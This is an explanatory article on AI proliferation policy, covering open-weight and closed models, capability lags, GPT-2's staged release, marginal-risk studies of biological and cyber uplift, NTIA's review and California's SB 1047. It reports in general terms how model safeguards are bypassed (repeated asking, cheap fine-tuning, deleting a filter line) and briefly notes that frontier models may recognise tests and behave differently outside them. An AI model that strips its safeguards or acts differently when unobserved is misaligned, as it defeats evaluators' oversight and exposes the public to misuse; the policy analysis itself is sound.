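# Calls for early action against AI proliferation: what they propose and how critics answer

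## What AI proliferation means and how advanced AI spreads

AI proliferation is the spread of advanced artificial intelligence to more companies, states and individuals, including some who would use it to do harm. The term comes from arms control, where proliferation means the spread of nuclear weapons and nonproliferation means policies to stop or delay it. Since 2019, researchers, companies and governments have urged such policies for AI, mostly before anyone could point to serious damage. Critics answer that the measures come too soon, do not work, concentrate power or hold back useful technology.

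AI usually spreads as a model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text and other data to write, reason and operate software. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes thousands of specialised chips and a large staff. Running the finished model takes far less, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, meaning they hold the weights themselves and sell access over the internet. Other developers, including the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

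### Who would receive it

Warnings about AI proliferation may concern criminals and terrorists, rival states, or simply a growing number of developers. A measure that works against one of these groups often does not affect the others.

Criminals and terrorists cannot build a frontier model, so they depend on what others publish or sell. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines the risk of open models reaching "malicious non-State actors". Most of the evidence so far concerns computer crime. When Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, security researchers quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) worried that automated hacking was becoming much cheaper. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported on its page *Open-weight models*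 that its staff had used the successor, GLM-5.3, to produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model developed them by studying security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

Rival states have their own money and engineers, so a published or stolen model mainly saves them time. The worry is that they will gain ground relative to other states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Chip export controls address this worry but do little about criminals who download a finished model.

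A growing number of developers can be a problem even if none means harm, because each decides separately what to release and with what safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Suppose each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous model and publishing it. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent; with twenty, it is about 64 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, since companies watch each other, but the most permissive developer still determines how well everyone is protected.

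### The channels of spread

Published research is the oldest channel. A laboratory describes a method in a paper, and engineers elsewhere rebuild it with their own data and chips. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and competitors have built on it since. Nobody can withdraw the knowledge once it is published, but readers still have to build a working system themselves, which makes this channel slow for anyone without resources.

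Publishing a model's weights gives users a working copy of the system. The developer uploads the weights to a repository such as Hugging Face, and users download them and run them on their own or rented machines. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of their own examples to change its behaviour, and then upload the altered version for others. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes releasing only the weights from full open source, in which the developer also releases the training data and code. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, which requires only the weights.

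Safeguards weaken at this step. The developer of a closed model monitors use, filters requests and bans abusers. These protections depend on controlling access, so they no longer apply once the model runs on somebody else's computer. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can remove that cheaply. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose.

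Tests of recent models support this. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that asking again a few times got round the refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. Anthropic has an interest in that result because it sells a competing closed product, but the result is consistent with what AISI saw in other open models.

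Open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. A developer can delete the original file, but it doesn't know who has copied the file and can't delete their copies. Those people can share the copies or run them offline, where nobody can observe the use. Licences that forbid certain uses do little to prevent them. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. A court might order one company to stop using a model, but the order would not affect the other copies.

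Under paid access, the model runs on the developer's computers and the customer receives only its answers. The developer can therefore close an account, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of breaking into software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Paid access is the only channel that the developer can close after opening it, although customers keep the answers they have already received.

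Theft of a closed model's weights puts a copy outside the developer's control. An intruder, or an employee with the right permissions, can copy the files and take them out of the company. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). At one byte each, they would take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The developer cannot get the copy back and may never learn that it exists. A state that steals a model has reason to keep it secret, so theft may give the model to only one new holder, whereas publication makes it available to everyone.

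Distillation, which requires no break-in, means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The copier buys ordinary access to the teacher and sends it a very large number of questions, chosen to cover the skills the copier wants. It saves the answers, with the written reasoning where the service shows it, and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student on the question-and-answer pairs, adjusting the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next word the teacher wrote. The copier still needs a decent base model and chips to train it on, and the student does not become an exact copy, since it learns best what the questions covered. But the copier saves much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. The teacher's developer can look for suspicious traffic and cut off the accounts, which stops further collection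 but does not affect the student.

Even without obtaining an existing model, other developers would build equally capable ones independently. Training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper as chips and methods improve, so many developers become able to afford what only one company could before. Because they build the models themselves, a government has no transfer to reverse. It can only slow the process by restricting a chokepoint, a scarce input such as advanced chips, and has to maintain the restriction for as long as it wants the delay.

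### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it first appears in an openly available one. Researchers usually measure it by giving an open-weight model a set of tests and finding when a closed model first reached the same score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with a general index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

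In cybersecurity the lag is about twice as long. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put the lag at four to seven months based on the older GLM-5.2, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That range combines two tests. On 70 short tasks, each measuring a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than tasks.

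The estimates of three months and of six or seven months differ partly because of when the lag was measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, after Epoch AI had published its cyber result. The lag also grows by a day every day until the next open release, when it drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on the day it came out. For people preparing defences, the lag at release matters most, because that is when the capability becomes available to everybody.

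The lag also depends on which skill is tested. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months across general abilities since January 2026. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months, so hacking is not the only skill in which open models trail by more than the average.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, puts open models' lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because developers can tune a model towards questions they know, or because the questions slip into its training data. If so, the published figures somewhat understate the lag. Comparisons over several years are also difficult because old tests become too easy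 to separate good models from better ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore divides the period since 2022 into eras and uses different benchmarks for each.

These figures all measure the lag behind models that the public or the testers could use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the lag behind the real frontier is longer. When progress is fast, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that a model can complete, and calculates that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long by the end of that period.

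### The argument for acting early

The general argument for early action is that the harm may be very large and the spread is irreversible. A developer that withholds a model that turns out to be safe can publish it later, and the public loses only some months of use, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't undo the release. Özcan and colleagues conclude that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be harmful in itself. The short lags strengthen the case, because legislatures seldom pass a law in four to seven months, so a government that starts only when a capability appears at the frontier will probably finish after it has spread.

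Acting early is worthwhile when p × r × H is greater than C, where p is the chance that release leads to serious harm, H is the size of that harm, r is the share of it that a delay would prevent, and C is the loss caused by the delay. Public debate tends to focus on p and H, but much of the disagreement is about r. If another developer will publish an equally capable model three months later, withholding this one prevents little, unless defenders use the three months to repair software and prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the lag an "adaptation buffer" for this reason. C is not always temporary, because licensing offices and reporting duties tend to outlive the danger that justified them, so the restriction may also be hard to reverse.

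### What "premature" can mean

Critics who call a measure premature may be making any of several claims, and a reply to one does not answer the others.

Critics may mean that nobody has shown that the model adds danger beyond what people can already do with existing tools, which researchers call its marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues concede that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not occurred by mid-2025, but reply that its absence does not prove safety. That is true, but the same argument would justify restricting any model, so it needs support from evidence about the specific model, such as a test result.

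A different claim is that the capability is not yet dangerous, which tests of present models can partly settle. In AISI's simulated network, which had no active defenders, GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of 32. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged the model significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In July 2026, a critic could fairly have relied on those findings. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues were reporting that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. The claim was correct for about one summer, which is why supporters of early rules want them in place before tests show that models are dangerous.

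The remaining claim is that the rule will become obsolete. It is common to use compute thresholds, which apply a rule only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Better methods and distillation let later developers reach the same ability with less computing, so the threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant to cover. This objection applies to fixed compute thresholds. Regulators could still update the rule or base it on what a model can do.

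Other critics think action comes too late. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that it is no longer possible to keep hacking ability from malicious users, and that organisations should harden their systems instead. Someone who holds this view may oppose the same bill as someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, but still want a lot of early action of a different kind.

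### What "harms innovation" can mean

Critics who say a rule harms innovation may mean compliance cost, which is the money and time developers spend on tests, records and lawyers. Much of this cost is the same for companies of any size, so it burdens small ones most. Exempting small developers largely addresses the complaint, but it leaves some capable models outside the rule.

Users bear the loss when access to open-weight models is restricted. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. A closed service would not have met either need. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights. These examples are persuasive for small or specialised models, but less so for the few most capable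 ones, which most proposals single out. Özcan and colleagues found little research on the economic benefits of advanced open-weight models.

Critics who warn of reduced competition fear that a few companies with closed models will be able to set prices and terms. Prices already differ widely between models. AISI estimates that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers pay these lower prices too, so people who argue for restriction also cite the estimates.

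Some critics object that a country that restricts its own models will lose ground to rivals. If the United States restricts its open-weight models, developers around the world can build on Chinese ones, which by Raschka's measure already lead the American ones by about three months. The strength of this objection depends on whether rivals would show similar restraint. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, then released them under a licence that allows almost any use.

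## Early calls to hold back model weights, from GPT-2 to the 2024 US review

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because it feared misuse. A dispute followed over whether developers should ever withhold model weights for safety reasons. In July 2024 a US federal agency advised against restrictions for the time being, largely because nobody had measured how much danger open models added.

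### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), only about half its samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and some described fires burning under water. The company worried about the volume of harmful text such models could produce. It expected people to use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages at little cost.

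The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a version with 124 million and withheld the larger weights, the training code and the dataset. It conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss rules for publication. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong and promised to revisit it in six months.

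In May the company adopted what it called staged release, publishing increasingly large versions and pausing after each to look for misuse. Before releasing the next size, it considered how easily people could use it to produce convincing text, whether others were about to publish something similar, and how much demand existed for harmless uses. It also shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from three of the four sizes.

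| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | none reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The outside researchers confirmed that people could misuse the model. In another Cornell experiment, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company considered that rate too low for the detector to be used alone.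 If such a detector also misjudged 5 per cent of human-written posts, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million.

Other developers caught up over the summer. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back their large models. But later in August, Brown University researchers Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that they had trained themselves, so OpenAI's restriction on the full-size model lasted about six months in practice.

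Many academics thought withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned whether the decision deserved such fanfare. The complaint about research had some merit, because outsiders could not check the main results or build detectors without the model. OpenAI did share it under agreements, but only with institutions it chose.

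When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Although larger models already existed by then, OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

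This outcome doesn't show that staged release prevented harm, because the Brown copy had been available for more than two months without any obvious wave of abuse. That suggests GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals. Still, the delay had few drawbacks, and it showed that a developer could withhold a model, let outsiders study it and then publish it.

Later attempts at partial release were less orderly. Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the service opened. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, and they leaked within about a week. A developer that wants to release a model in stages therefore has to be able to keep the weights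 secure until it publishes them.

### The 2023 argument for keeping some models closed

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) proposed a general policy that developers should not openly release some future models, "at least not initially". These models would match or exceed people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, and might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack the computers that run a power grid. They did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish, and they thought that openness had so far done much more good than harm.

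Their argument starts from the fact that a model costs far more to train than to run. They estimated that training Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Publishing a model's weights therefore gives people an ability that few of them could have built themselves. Recipients can also switch off the safeguards. For example, deleting a single line of code removed Stable Diffusion's safety filter.

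Supporters of openness usually reply that publication helps defenders more than attackers, as it often does in ordinary software. Seger and colleagues answer with an analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. When someone publishes a software flaw, attackers would probably have found it anyway, programmers can usually repair it completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair to most users. AI models differ in all three respects. Publishing the weights gives attackers much information they could not easily have got otherwise. Developers often can't find what causes a model's bad behaviour, so their repairs tend to be partial. A safety update to a model typically removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version. Shevlane and Dafoe called their conclusion tentative, since the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders varies with the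 model and the type of attack.

Seger and colleagues also argue that developers can get many of the benefits of openness more safely. One way is staged release, as with GPT-2. Another is structured access, in which the developer keeps the model closed and decides what each kind of user may do. Ordinary customers might only send questions, while approved researchers might examine the model's internal workings or fine-tune it under supervision. Developers could also pay people who report dangerous model behaviour. They suggest spreading control over AI more widely through citizens' assemblies and elected oversight boards, because publishing weights gives little power to people who lack the skills or computers to use them.

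These substitutes have weaknesses, some of which the paper concedes. A company that grants access can steer research away from embarrassing questions by refusing certain permissions, so the paper favors having an independent body decide who gets in. Companies might also cite safety to keep out competitors.

The authors recommend a risk assessment before any open release. They also want testers to try to fine-tune the model for harm, since testing only the safeguarded version would miss what users can do after release. The authors expect that some developers will not do this voluntarily, so governments might hold developers liable for foreseeable damage or require a licence before release. Liability is more flexible, but a court can act only after the damage, when the weights are already public.

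This proposal depends on someone being able to tell when a model has become too dangerous. In 2023 the evidence of such danger consisted of early signs and forecasts. The most specific forecast came from Anthropic, whose biosecurity testers judged that models probably gave a would-be attacker little help at that time but could give serious help "in the next two to three years".

### The reply: measure the marginal risk

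In February 2024, 25 researchers answered that such warnings failed to compare open models with the technology people already had. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of search engines, older software and closed models. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but their method does not depend on trusting them. It has six steps, borrowed from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats.

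Gopal and colleagues warned in 2023 that open models could give people access to pandemic viruses. In their study, volunteers questioned a copy of Llama 2 without its safeguards, and some obtained most of the information they sought. An analyst using the framework of Kapoor and colleagues would first identify who would attack, with what resources and by what method. Gopal and colleagues did this clearly, describing individuals without training who obtain and create a pathogen. The analyst would then ask how likely such an attack is without any open model, and what obstacles already exist, such as controls on buying materials and the scarcity of people with the right laboratory skills. Kapoor and colleagues found that the 2023 study did not explain how an attacker would manage without AI and only partly described existing defences.

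The fourth step is to compare the model with the alternatives. If it gives a correct answer about a virus, for example, the analyst checks whether an ordinary search would have produced the same answer, and whether a closed model would have given it to someone who knew how to get round the safeguards. Gopal and colleagues made neither check, and much of the information was on the public internet. Next, the analyst considers how easily society could strengthen its defences. Their study proposed legal liability and compulsory insurance without evidence that either would work against a determined attacker. Last, the analyst states the assumptions that could overturn the result. For example, the marginal risk would rise if a future model could help design a new pathogen, and fall if better information became available online.

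Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to studies of seven kinds of misuse and found six of the seven incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study may still be right. In their own trial assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers had long used automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, the results had already harmed people, and the programs ran on a phone, so withholding further models would not help much.

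As its authors acknowledge, the framework does not weigh the risk of a release against the benefits, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. It also favours release whenever evidence is missing, unless a government says who must do the research and what happens in the meantime.

How risky a model's release appears depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 partly because its credibility score was only 0.19 higher than that of the previous size. It was 0.84 higher than that of the version published in May. A regulator that compares each new model only with the last one could approve a long series of small increases without ever considering their sum. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, avoids this problem but makes recent open models look more dangerous than they are, because withholding one more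 would not remove those already available.

### The first experiments on biological uplift

Researchers call the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task "uplift". Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, measured it for RAND, a US research institute. They asked teams of three to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. The twelve main teams worked on four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and a different chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. The chatbots dated from summer 2023.

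Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1, for a wholly unworkable plan, to 9, for one without flaws. The biologists scored biological feasibility, B, and the security specialists scored operational feasibility, O. The researchers combined the scores into a measure of viability:

viability = √(B × O)

This formula gives a low score to a plan that fails on either operations or biology. One team with a chatbot scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave a viability of 2.37, whereas a simple average would have given 2.88.

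The plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and those written without one 3.52. A difference this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.64), so the experiment found no sign that the chatbots helped. None of the plans was good enough to guide an effective attack. Some participants said the chatbot saved time but gave them no information they could not find in published papers, and others complained that checking its answers slowed them down.

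Only twelve teams took part, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the true effect could have been an improvement of up to 0.8 points. Even an improvement that large would have raised the average score only to about 4.3, a score the judges gave to plans with multiple flaws.

Differences between teams mattered more than access to a chatbot. The researchers also recruited three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two of these, which had little knowledge of biology or chatbots, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, which was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams, but its chat records showed that it did well mainly by reading scientific papers carefully. Fewer judges scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other teams'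 scores by more than half a point on average.

One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, which makes the result harder to apply to open-weight models, whose users can remove the refusals. In a trial OpenAI published the same month, Patwardhan and colleagues gave half of 100 participants access to GPT-4, and the biologists among them received a version that did not refuse. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the average score by 0.88 for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues cited both trials as evidence that models added little to what the internet offered.

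RAND went further in its publicity, announcing that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this might overstate the result, because the teams had only written plans. Mouton and colleagues had acknowledged the same limit in their report. An attacker also has to grow, store and release a pathogen, and history suggests that these steps are hard. Of the 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years in the database that Mouton and colleagues used, 36 involved a biological weapon, and at least half of those killed nobody. A chatbot that helped with practical work in the laboratory could therefore matter more than one that improved a written plan. According to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory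 began testing in July 2024 whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive.

### Why the US government chose to monitor open weights

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered a review of open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA received 332 public comments and considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it recommended monitoring and kept open the option of restricting some classes of model later.

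NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adopted the marginal-risk approach, comparing open models with closed models and other existing technologies, partly so that the government would not treat open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives. On that test, the agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Restrictions would also sacrifice some benefits of open weights, which let smaller organisations take part in AI research, reduced the dominance of a few large developers, and allowed hospitals or banks to use a model without sending confidential data to anyone. In a passage quoted by Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA argued that even with perfect predictions of what future models would do, the marginal risks and benefits would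 be "extremely difficult" to quantify.

NTIA advised the government to define indicators and thresholds for each risk, sponsor research and safety tests, and, if necessary, require developers to undergo audits. It did not set a numerical threshold for changing its own recommendation. The official definition of the models under review indicates which findings would count most, because it covers models that could substantially help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, could carry out powerful automated cyberattacks, or could escape human control. If monitoring showed that the risk from open models had risen, the government could limit access to them or take a milder measure.

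NTIA also wanted officials to track the capability lag so that they would know how much warning they had. It recognised that proof that an ability was dangerous might emerge only after somebody had developed or released a model that had it. If that model was open, the proof would come too late to withhold it.

### Whether the risk is still small

The early judgement has held up worst in cybersecurity. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for software flaws with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Researchers at Epoch AI have since used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox. This is evidence of what the model can do, but not of how many criminals have done the same. Still, the model did far more than the tools available in 2024, so the finding of low marginal risk no longer holds for this kind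 of attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using general-purpose AI. It could not determine whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the technology.

The evidence on biological risk is now mixed. Anthropic's 2023 forecast proved about right for written plans. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. In one of those tests, participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high on a plan for acquiring such a weapon as participants with only the internet. Bengio's group reported that several developers added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason. Anthropic designed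 and scored its own test, but the gap is much wider than any RAND or OpenAI measured in 2024.

Laboratory work has shown a weaker effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the beginners' chances or more than doubled them.

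In biology, "little marginal risk" is no longer a safe description of planning, and for laboratory work it has been neither proven nor disproven. The trials tested models from 2025, and both closed and open models have improved since.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing tools. Testing has also become harder, because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently outside tests. The framework proposes matching the testing effort to the model. An open model more capable than the best closed models would receive the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release.

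## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In August 2024, a month after NTIA advised the US government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February, would have required developers to take care that their largest models did not cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted narrower laws that keep parts of it.

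### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered serious crimes on the same scale, committed by a model with little human oversight. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a simple version of the marginal-risk test.

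The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, including by sophisticated hackers, and to be able to shut it down promptly. The developer also had to write a safety plan describing its tests, how those tests accounted for later changes such as fine-tuning, and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted copy of the plan and let the state's attorney general see the rest. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

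The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026, and to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million, and a court could add damages. Liability for harm done by a model depended on whether its developer had taken reasonable care, and a court could compare the developer's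 safety plan with those of similar companies.

### What the amendments changed

Wiener and his colleagues rewrote the bill repeatedly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between June and late August alone. The April version was much harder on developers, especially those that publish weights.

| | April 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or performance similar to that of a 2024 model of that size | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million |
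| Safety standard | Reasonable assurance against dangerous abilities, or that safeguards will prevent critical harm | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Shutdown | All copies in the possession of "a person" | Copies the developer controls |
| Versions fine-tuned by others | Always derivatives of the original model | New models with a new responsible developer, above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million |
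| Yearly statement | To a new state division, under penalty of perjury | To the attorney general, with no mention of perjury |

The April version also let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying before training that it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities. Few developers could have known this before training. The legislature removed the exemption and chose a standard that courts already apply in other negligence cases.

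### The open-source objection

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off the copies or see what people do with them. The April version of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, its copies and its derivatives on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The drafters did not specify which person. If the phrase included anyone who had downloaded the model, no open-weight developer could have complied, and only closed models could legally have crossed the threshold.

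The August text solved that problem by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls. It put the same limit on incident reports and reserved one of nine seats on a new supervisory board for a member of the open-source community. In an analysis of the bill, California State Assembly staff assured users of open models that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The staff also denied that the bill created a licensing regime, and they were right in the sense that no official had to approve a release.

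The objection still had some force, because the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also took account of altered copies. A closed developer could show reasonable care partly by monitoring users and banning abusers after release, while an open-weight developer had to do all its work beforehand and consider what strangers might do to the model. Even after the amendments, the bill would therefore have burdened open release more. Its supporters could answer that open release also carries more risk, since nobody can recall published weights. The extra burden was mostly testing for a model with no dangerous abilities even after fine-tuning, and the bill was meant to discourage publication of models that had such abilities.

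The rule on fine-tuning also had a gap. Anyone who altered a model using more than $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations became the developer of a new model, which relieved the original company of much of the responsibility. A copy altered with fewer operations counted as a derivative of the original, but the definition, read literally, included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less. The original developer still had to consider such changes in its safety tests, but a court might have struggled to decide whether the bill covered harm from a cheaply altered copy.

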